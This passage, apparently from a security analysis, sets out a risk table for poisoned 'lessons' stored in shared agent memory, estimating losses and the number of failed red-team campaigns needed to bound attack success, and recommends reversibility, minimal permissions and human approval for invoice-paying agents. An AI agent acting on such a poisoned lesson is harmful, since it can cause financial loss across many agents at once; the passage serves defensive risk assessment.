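| What the agents do | Loss per successful campaign | Highest acceptable success rate | Failed campaigns needed to show it |
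|---|---|---|---|
| Draft notes that a person reads | $100 | Any | None |
| Change code in a test environment | $5,000 | 10% | About 30 |
| Pay invoices | $1,000,000 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |

For agents that draft notes, the expected loss is only $2,000 a year even if every campaign succeeds, so a basic filter against spam and errors is enough. For agents in a test environment, a skilled team could run the 30 campaigns in a few weeks. The loss per campaign assumes that someone notices the poisoned lesson quickly. If 50 agents act on it before anyone deletes it, the loss could be 50 times as large, and the acceptable rate falls from 10% to 0.2%. Being able to find a lesson, remove it and undo what agents did because of it can therefore matter as much as the filter. The agencies' joint guidance advises operators to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until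 evaluation methods mature.

No operator could run 6,000 independent campaigns with skilled attackers, so testing alone cannot justify letting lessons influence agents that pay invoices. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. An agent that pays invoices could learn from a lesson which file format a supplier accepts, but it would take the supplier's bank details from a record that agents cannot edit, and a person would have to approve any change to those details.
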